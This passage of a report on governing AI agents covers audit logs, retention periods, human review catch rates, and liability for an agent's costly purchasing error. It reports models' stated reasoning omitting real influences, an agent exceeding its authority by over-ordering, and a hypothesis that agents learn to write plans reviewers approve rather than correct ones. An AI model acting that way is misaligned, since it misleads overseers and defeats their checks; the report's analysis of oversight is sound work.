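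The IETF's work is more specific to agents. A working group has adopted the draft with the seven minimum items, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), according to its IETF page. Another IETF draft would link what the user wanted, who delegated the task, what the agent had permission to do and what it did. Logging by an independent third party is only optional in that draft. Zhao wants standards to require a named second writer for every important type of action, which would address the main weakness found in the *Hearsay* tests.

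All of these IETF documents are drafts. Their use of "MUST" tells engineers how to comply with the draft and creates no legal duty.

### How long firms must keep records

The periods vary widely, partly because the laws cover different kinds of record. The AI Act periods below come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and those in California's privacy rules come from a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

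| Rule | What the firm must keep | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, if the firm controls them | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | The developer's technical and quality documents for a high-risk system | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into use |
| California privacy regulations | Risk assessments | As long as the processing continues, or five years after the assessment, whichever is later |
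| California privacy regulations | Cybersecurity audit documents | At least five years after the audit |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | Three years |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Information that a developer removes from published safety documents | Five years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | A brokerage's business communications | Three years |
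| Massachusetts settlement with Earnest | Documents on lending decisions | Four years |

The longest retention periods apply to documents about a system rather than records of what it did. A developer that starts selling a recruitment agent in 2028 must still have the technical documents in 2037, but it could delete the log of a particular rejection after six months if that period suits the agent's purpose. An investigator might then be able to read how the agent was supposed to rank applicants, but not how it ranked the applicant who complained.

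None of these rules covers the kettle shop's refund log, so the shop has to choose how long to keep it. In England, a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, which is a reason to keep some record of each claim for that long.

### Keeping less personal data

Data protection law limits that choice. Under the principle of data minimisation, a firm should hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise. According to VDE, the international logging standard reserves long-term storage for logs that a firm needs for legal or regulatory purposes.

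A refund log can easily contain too much personal information. A customer may send a photo of her kitchen, or explain that she needs the kettle quickly because she is ill. The shop could delete the conversation and photo after a few months and keep only the claim number, dates, policy version, amount and decision. Six years later, it could still prove that the agent refused the claim on day 39, but not that the photo showed a working kettle.

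Deleting an entry would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the personal content and building the chain from a code calculated from that content. After the retention period, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the code, so the chain can still be verified. However, the code can reveal content that is easy to guess. Someone who suspects that the erased field held a particular postcode could calculate the code for that postcode and check whether it matches. Adding a secret random value to the content before calculating the code would prevent this.

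Logs can also create a security risk if they record access tokens, the digital keys that agents often use to enter other systems. Kasselman recommends recording an identifier or a hash of each token instead, because a thief who copied the log could use any tokens it contained.

### Records as evidence against the firm

Firms may have to hand over the records they keep. If authorities make a reasoned request, Article 21 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to give them access to the logs it controls. In California, the privacy agency and the attorney general can demand a firm's risk assessments on 30 days' notice, according to Manatt.

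Recording less is risky, though some firms may think it safer because a log can be evidence that staff ignored a warning. The state can still demand written answers, and customers have their own copies of the refusal emails. A log may also limit the firm's losses. Suppose the shop's agent refused 1,200 claims and 60 customers complained. The shop can use its log to find the claims made between day 31 and day 60 and repay those customers before anybody sues. Without a log, it can't show how many of the other 1,140 refusals were correct, and the state may seek refunds for everyone.

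A firm can reduce the risk by setting a deletion schedule in advance and following it. Once it expects an investigation or a lawsuit, it has to suspend the schedule for any relevant records.

### An agent's explanation is not a record of its cause

Some logs also store the agent's reasoning. The entry for the broken kettle might include the sentence "I refused this claim because the customer missed the deadline." The log can prove that the model produced that sentence, but not that the missed deadline caused the refusal.

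A language model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In a common type of experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and find that the model changes its answer to match, often without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Stated reasoning can still be useful, and OpenAI relied on it to reconstruct what its agents were trying to do. But it is better to check it against other evidence than to accept it as a true account.

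Readers tend to give an agent's own words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine agents' records and identify which of the passages the models cited had support beyond the agent's own account. All three overestimated the share of passages with such support, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

A better way to test an explanation is to run the claim again with one fact changed. The shop could give the agent the same kettle claim 50 times, with the delivery date changed to 10 days before the claim. If the agent still refuses most of the time, the deadline was probably not the main reason. The shop could then change the customer's name or the tone of her message and see whether the result changes.

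The test requires the original prompt, data and model version, so it depends on what the log recorded. It may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model. The test shows how the agent usually behaves, which is strong evidence about 1,200 refusals as a group but weaker evidence about any one of them.

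## Human review and whether it works

An audit log can show that a manager approved a refund, but not that she would have noticed if it was wrong. In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents missed many errors, often while confident in their work. How much this matters depends on when a firm involves a person and how many actions that person must check.

### Four ways to involve a person

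A firm can have someone approve every action in advance, approve only the actions above a threshold, watch the agent in real time and stop it if needed, or check a sample of its actions afterwards.

| Arrangement | At the kettle shop | Duties it could help to meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before each action | A clerk confirms every refund and refusal | Human involvement in significant decisions, under UK and EU data protection law and California's rules, if the reviewer properly considers each case |
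| Approval above a threshold | The agent handles claims up to £50 and a manager decides the rest | FINRA's rule that a supervisor must usually approve a message before it goes to many ordinary investors; a settlement or contract that reserves large payments for a person |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | A supervisor watches a dashboard and can halt the agent | The EU AI Act's requirements, from December 2027, that people can monitor and interrupt high-risk systems |
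| Sampling afterwards | A manager checks 50 closed claims every Friday | FINRA's supervision rule; the FCA's duty to monitor customers' outcomes; the CMA's advice on regular review |

A threshold for human review has to be based on the right measure. In the Christmas error, the shop's agent wrongly refused claims for £40 kettles, and a rule that sends refunds above £50 to a manager would have missed all of them. A fraudster could also avoid review by splitting a £400 refund into eight refunds of £50.

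An agent that takes 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day takes one about every three seconds, which is too fast for a supervisor to read each one live. The supervisor can instead watch totals, such as the number of refusals per hour, and stop the agent if they jump.

Checking a sample of decisions after they are made does not count as human involvement in a particular decision, because a rejected applicant, for example, will already have been turned down. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the CMA advises regular human-led reviews of marketing, prices, refunds and complaints, and sampling suits those reviews.

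A firm can combine these arrangements, as ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend.

### 10,000 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 50 of them wrong. At three minutes per action, reviewing all 10,000 takes 500 hours, which would require about 63 people working eight-hour days.

The firm instead has software flag the riskiest 2%, which leaves 200 actions and 10 hours of review. The flags include 30 of the 50 errors, and reviewers catch 70% of those:

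50 errors × 60% flagged × 70% caught = 21 errors caught

The other 29 pass. Reviewers approved nine of them by mistake, and nobody looked at the other 20.

Full review would also miss some errors. At the same 70% catch rate, reviewers would find 35 errors, so the firm would pay for 490 more hours to catch 14 more errors, or 35 hours per extra error. That would not be worthwhile for £40 refunds, but it might be for drug doses. The catch rate would probably fall too, because only one action in 200 would be wrong, compared with about one in seven flagged actions.

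If the catch rate falls from 70% to 40% and nothing else changes, reviewers catch 12 errors and 38 pass. The firm still pays for 10 hours and has 200 completed reviews on file, so its records of who reviewed what would not show the problem.

A random daily sample of 200 actions would contain only one error on average, so it is a poor way to stop individual mistakes. It works better for estimating the agent's error rate. If that rate doubled, the samples would contain about 14 errors a week instead of seven, which should prompt an investigation.

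### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The 70% in the example looks high next to the lowest figure from recent research, 13.6%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 13.6%, reviewers in the example would catch four of the 30 flagged errors, and 46 errors in total would pass.

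That number is weak evidence about how a trained reviewer would handle a short queue. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad command would not have harmed them. The dangerous request was also hidden among routine ones, whereas a reviewer of flagged actions knows that each one may be wrong. And Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment is still strong evidence that people click through long series of requests.

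Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Reviewers also struggle when an error is not obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Although the researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a firm can't identify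 bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. More time may have helped them, but fixing a defect once it is found also takes time. The study covers one kind of work in a laboratory, so its 39% figure is not an estimate for refunds or loans.

People without technical jobs may instead struggle to judge whether an agent has gone beyond its task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 such people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which nobody had asked for. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.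 They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions.

The result is a warning for firms that expect thresholds and standing rules to make reviewers more careful. But no real money or data was at risk, and some of the extra actions may have been welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed each action individually let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. An employee checking a company's agent would need to know what the company had authorised, not just whether an action seemed helpful.

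The largest study of professionals tested AI recommendations rather than AI agents. Researchers at the European Commission ran an online experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, with recommendations from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In later interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

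Discrimination is particularly hard to catch one case at a time. A recruiter who sees one rejected woman can't tell whether the system favors men, but someone who checks 1,000 past decisions might find that it recommended 30% of the men and 18% of similarly qualified women. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a reviewer would spot a wrong payment, but it is a good reason to check overall results as well as individual decisions.

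Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to active monitoring. That is plausible, but the data doesn't show how well users supervised the agent, including whether they interrupted at the right moments. In 17% of interruptions, the reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

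The company also found that 73% of agents' tool calls through its public interface appeared to have some human involvement. Its own model classified the calls, without access to any checks that customers carried out elsewhere. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how many errors people caught.

### False assurance and blame

Critics argue that a legal requirement for human review can make a system look safer than it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them few practical ways to do it. As people hand over more work, they also get less practice in the skills they need to check it.

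Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains its agent on approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers could teach the agent to write plans that are easy to approve instead of plans that are right. This is a hypothesis, but a reasonable one, because the training would reward approval whether or not anyone had read the plan.

The same requirement can shift blame to the reviewer. Suppose the kettle shop gives one clerk two hours a day to check 200 flagged refunds, or 36 seconds each. She approves a fraudulent refund of £900. The log shows her name, the time and her approval, but not the manager's decision that 36 seconds was enough. Dismissing her doesn't solve the problem if her replacement gets the same two hours.

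McClune adds that workplaces penalise people for overriding the system, even though the law requires someone who can. A clerk who stops 30 refunds to look into them may miss her targets, even if she was right to stop them.

Blaming the clerk would not necessarily protect the shop from the CMA. At a British bank, the FCA could ask a senior manager why the reviewer had so little time. In both cases, the regulator would be acting after customers had relied on a cursory check.

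### Conditions for effective review

Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from badly designed jobs. They argue that reviewers can do much better with enough time, the authority to say no, the right information and regular measurement of their performance.

Some evidence supports parts of this argument. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants readily spotted faulty code when a failed check pointed to the problem. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections presumably reflect taste, but people seem to engage more with a whole plan than with a series of commands.

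A reviewer's authority depends on incentives as well as job descriptions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an agent's work, and that firms drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. They also suggest that reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks, and record their own view before they see the agent's.

Measuring the catch rate matters most for answering the charge of false assurance, because it replaces a guess with evidence. A firm can plant known errors among the actions that reviewers check. In the earlier example, it could add 10 a day to the 200 flagged actions, which would take half an hour to review, and block them from taking effect. If reviewers caught 20 of the 50 errors planted in a working week, the firm would know that their catch rate was closer to 40% than 70%.

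The May 2026 edition of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends tracking how often and how quickly people override an agent. These figures are easier to collect than to interpret. If the override rate falls from 10% to 2%, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. Checking whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors can distinguish between the two.

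Testing reviewers with planted errors also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their work to whatever is measured. A clerk judged only on planted errors could score well by rejecting every doubtful refund, so the shop would also have to count the valid claims she turned down. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or the test will show only that she can spot obvious fakes.

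None of these studies tested a workplace that provided all four conditions, so the reply is a good guide to designing the job but not yet proof that it works. Better reviewers also wouldn't fix the 20 errors in the example that the software never flagged. Automated checks can help catch those, and in Anthropic's test the human reviewers stopped only six commands that the automated check missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

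### What regulators expect

Several authorities accept that people cannot review everything an agent does. IMDA writes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale", and the five-country guidance makes a similar point. Kate Jones, chief executive of the DRCF, says in its summary of talks with firms that agents work "at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed" (DRCF, 2026).

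Like the five-country guidance, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible if the firm measures reliability independently of its ordinary reviewers. Otherwise, poor review makes the agent look more reliable and strengthens the case for reducing review. In the example, a firm that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would record 21 a day at a 70% catch rate and 12 at 40%, although the agent made 50 a day in both cases.

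In *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a response to the DRCF, UK Finance says regulators' expectations are unclear on how much human oversight firms should maintain, and on when and how to provide it. The trade body, which represents about 300 financial firms, argues that requirements for a human in the loop can seem "fundamentally at odds" with agents that make decisions by themselves.

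Most of the laws require human involvement only in certain decisions, or oversight in proportion to the risk, which limits the conflict between human review and automation. An agent that reads a bank's internal documents doesn't need approval for every search. The conflict remains for a bank whose agent decides 10,000 loan applications a day, because every decision is significant and no threshold would exempt the routine ones from review.

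Under British data protection law, that bank can generally automate the decisions if it provides safeguards such as human intervention on request. If the bank refuses 4,000 applicants and 1% of them ask for a review, the 40 half-hour reviews would take 20 hours. That is far less than 500 hours, but the bank would depend on applicants to notice its mistakes.

UK Finance is right that firms lack a clear standard, and the CMA's later advice on checking agents does not supply one. But UK Finance opposes new guidance for now and would rather discuss the uncertainties with regulators. These talks could help its members, but a small shop that uses an AI agent for refunds would learn little from them unless the regulators published the answers.

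## Liability: statutes, contracts and insurance

Reviewers miss some of an agent's errors, and somebody has to pay for them. Suppose a kettle shop in California needs 100 kettles. It rents a purchasing agent from a software firm, which built the agent on another company's model. The agent orders 10,000 kettles from a wholesaler at $20 each, so the bill is $200,000 instead of $2,000, and nobody at the shop notices until the trucks arrive. The shop sells the extra 9,900 to a discounter for $8 each, losing $118,800, and spends $11,200 on storage and transport, for a total loss of $130,000.

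### Who owes the wholesaler

US law accepted contracts made by software long before language models existed. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Every state has adopted it except New York, which has its own statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under UETA, two companies' software can form a contract even if no person at either company reviewed it.

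The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies only if the software's action is "legally attributable" to the person it binds, as a newsletter from the software company TinyFish points out. The shop meets that condition fairly clearly, because it chose the agent to buy its stock and gave it access to the shop's account, and neither the software firm nor the model company offered to buy the kettles.

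The outcome is less certain when an agent exceeds its authority, a question that Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises. A human buyer who ignored her spending limit could still bind the shop if the shop had led the wholesaler to believe she could place such orders. UETA's drafters treated software as a tool and held its user responsible for the results, which makes it even harder for the shop to argue that the order doesn't bind it. But they had in mind software that follows preset instructions, and expected that courts might have to reinterpret the Act if agents became autonomous.

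Courts have barely begun to decide who is responsible for what AI agents do. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found "little to no existing caselaw" on the question, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The case was Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts and placed orders for them. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person" and found that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, partly because the agent's instructions passed through the customer's own device (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*).

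By the same reasoning, the kettle shop would be the buyer. But the court was applying the federal hacking statute, whose intent requirement fits agents poorly, and it limited its ruling to computer access. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

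### Escaping the order

The shop's best argument against the wholesaler is that the order was a mistake. A US court can release a company from a contract over a serious mistake if the other side had reason to know about it and the company had not accepted the risk. If the shop had ordered between 80 and 120 kettles every month for three years, an order for 10,000 should have looked wrong to the wholesaler. The argument is much weaker if this was the shop's first order. The wholesaler could reply that the shop accepted the risk by letting an agent buy without a spending limit.

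The wholesaler may also have used an agent, in which case nobody there knew about the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in 2020, after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. It asked what the programmer had known and refused to undo the trades on the ground of mistake. That test suits software with fixed rules but is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer wrote a rule for how it should handle unusually large kettle orders.

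UETA gives the shop a stronger right to cancel if the two companies had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. For example, their contract might require the wholesaler to telephone before accepting any order above 500 kettles. If the shop did its part and the wholesaler forgot to call, the shop can cancel, because the call would have exposed the mistake. The drafters give a very similar example, in which a buyer's computer changes an order for 100 items to 1,000.

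Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that users can avoid an agent's purchase if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The provision it relies on protects only an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software, such as a customer who types 10 instead of 1 at an automated checkout. It does not protect a company whose own agent got the number wrong.

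International law may become more favourable to the shop. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracts, which has no force until a country enacts it. It would attribute the order to the shop even though the result was unexpected. But an optional article would stop the wholesaler from relying on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. Unlike the American law of mistake, the article would apply whether or not the shop had accepted the risk.

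### California's ban on blaming the agent

If the shop has to pay the wholesaler, it will want the money back from the software firm. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

The defence might otherwise have worked because a careless defendant can sometimes escape liability if an independent event came between its conduct and the harm. An analysis for the California Legislature warned that companies could present an AI system's own decision as such an event. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, but it became law in October 2025.

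AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a new claim. The shop must still prove that the software firm broke a promise or was careless, and that this caused the loss. The firm can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the shop ignored a spending limit in the settings. The law also applies to the shop as a user of AI, so if the wholesaler sues, the shop can't defend itself by saying its agent acted alone.

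AB 316 also does not override a limit on liability in the shop's contract. US courts generally settle disputes over purely financial losses between business partners under their contract, so the statute will probably matter more to parties outside the contract. A company whose servers an agent attacks, for example, is not bound by the supplier's terms because it never agreed to them.

### The EU's new product liability rules

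A shop in the EU would not recover this loss under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) either. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it counts software as a product. That includes software customers use online, according to the recitals reproduced by Lexaris. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used purely for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive does not cover money an agent loses.

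It could cover a personal agent that deletes the only copies of a family's photographs when asked to free up space on a laptop. The family could claim from the company that sold the agent under its own name and, if a defect in the model caused the problem, from the model's developer too. Either company might have to pay the full amount, and no contract term can limit what they owe the family.

The directive also gives companies a reason to keep good records. Once the family shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's log. If the company withholds the log, the court presumes that the agent was defective. A company that never kept a log may still face this presumption if the technology makes the defect too difficult to prove and the family shows that a defect is likely. Without a log, the company would struggle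 to rebut the presumption.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states had until 9 December to write them into national law, but many were late. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), but Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In a country without a new law, the family generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

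The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness caused a loss, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In October 2026, the AI Act negotiator Brando Benifei discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving the rules.

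### Contract terms for a purchasing agent

The kettle shop's recovery therefore depends mostly on its contract with the software firm. The table shows what a well-advised shop might ask for.

| Term | Example | Effect on the kettle order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on authority | The agent cannot spend more than $5,000 without a manager's approval | The order waits for a manager |
| Warranty, a promise about the product | The agent will order the quantity the shop enters | The shop can point to a broken promise |
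| Indemnity, a promise to cover someone's losses | The software firm pays claims that result from the agent's errors | The firm pays the wholesaler's claim |
| Liability cap | The firm's maximum liability is $200,000 | The cap exceeds the shop's loss |
| Audit right | The shop can see the firm's test results | The shop might learn that nobody tested large orders |
| Incident reporting | The firm reports known faults within 24 hours | The shop might cancel before the kettles leave the warehouse |
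| Logs | The firm keeps a record of every order for four years | The shop can prove that it entered 100 |

Quick reporting could save a lot of money. If the shop cancelled before delivery, the wholesaler could probably claim only its lost profit. At $3 per kettle, that would be $29,700 on the extra 9,900 kettles, less than a quarter of the $130,000.

Suppliers' standard terms are usually less generous. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies offering shopping agents use disclaimers for transactions between users and merchants. It adds that a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user if the court finds the term grossly unfair. A business would find it harder than a consumer would to persuade a court of this.

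### How a low cap divides the loss

Software suppliers often cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the shop pays $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, and can prove that the software firm broke its warranty. These illustrative caps would divide the $130,000 as follows:

| Cap | Software firm pays | Shop bears | Shop's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year's fees | $6,000 | $124,000 | 95% |
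| Three years' fees | $18,000 | $112,000 | 86% |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | 23% |
| No cap | $130,000 | $0 | 0% |

The first cap also protects the model company. If a fault in the model caused the error, the software firm could try to recover its loss from the model company, but that loss is only $6,000. The shop has no contract with the model company, so it would need a claim not based on a contract to recover anything from it. The shop, which knows least about how the agent works, is left with the remaining $124,000.

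### Insurance for agents' mistakes

The shop's general liability insurance would not pay for the kettles, even if it had no exclusion for AI. Such policies mainly cover injuries to other people, damage to their property and certain advertising claims, not a business's own bad purchases.

Insurers have also been removing AI risks that these policies used to cover by default. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard American policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). If a shop's AI customer service agent tells a customer that a recalled kettle is safe and the kettle burns her, the insurer could use this exclusion to refuse to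 pay.

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition would include most agents built on language models, but probably not older software that reorders stock by fixed rules. Some insurers go further and exclude any loss involving AI, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*. Not every policy has an AI exclusion, but MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* warns that many small business owners don't know whether theirs does.

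Other policies may still help. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that employment practices insurance might cover discrimination by a hiring tool. In the kettle case, the most relevant policy is probably the software firm's errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over faulty technology or services. But it pays only what the firm owes, so a $6,000 cap in the contract limits the insurance payment too.

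Insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI, although Fenwick's *End Silent AI* finds that exclusions are more common. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The same year, a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began combining insurance for agents with audits against its own safety and security standard. Such an audit could put more pressure on a supplier than official guidance does, because the supplier can lose its cover if it fails.

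Agents that sign contracts are a particular concern for insurers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026). An insurer asked to cover an AI agent that makes purchases would have good reason to require a spending limit, since one order could otherwise exceed years of premiums.

### Duties that a contract cannot transfer

The shop and the software firm can divide the $130,000 however they like, but their agreement does not bind a regulator. If the firm advertised that its agent "never exceeds your budget", the FTC or a state attorney general could investigate the firm for deception, regardless of the liability cap in its contract. An indemnity may shift the cost of a penalty to another company, but it does not transfer the legal duty.

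Sometimes the law prevents companies from transferring even the cost. Britain's FCA forbids firms from insuring themselves against its fines. UNCITRAL's model law provides more generally that a company does not escape the consequences of breaking a law merely because it used an automated system.

If a US-listed company owned the shop, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would also require reliable financial records and controls. Its managers would remain responsible for those controls even if the software firm ran the agent and held its logs. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that regulators need to update their audit trail standards for AI-generated logs. Until they do, the company needs a contract that gives it access to the logs, because it cannot meet its duty without them.

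### Whether liability improves oversight

The usual argument for liability is that companies take more care when they have to pay for their mistakes. There is little direct evidence on whether this works for AI agents, but the kettle example shows how a low cap on liability can weaken the effect.

Suppose the software firm has 1,000 customers like the shop. A check for unusual quantities would cost $50,000 a year and prevent five errors of this size, saving $650,000. Without a cap, the firm would have a strong reason to build the check. With a $6,000 cap, the check would save the firm only $30,000 in compensation, leaving it $20,000 a year worse off. The firm might still build it to protect its reputation, particularly if customers talk to each other.

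The shop, by contrast, bears nearly the whole loss, so it has strong reason to be careful. It can easily put a spending limit on the agent's payment card, but it can't test the agent on thousands of orders or repair the model. Liability may therefore give deployers good reason to set limits and review large purchases before they go through, but do little about faults that only the developer can fix.

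A large retailer can negotiate a higher liability cap, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms or go without the agent. With caps this low, contracts mainly shift risk to smaller firms.

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that pays someone harmed by a defective software component in its product can normally try to recover the money from the company that supplied the component. If the supplier is a small software company, the manufacturer can agree in advance to give up that right. This protection requires the manufacturer's consent, so it also depends on the supplier's bargaining power.
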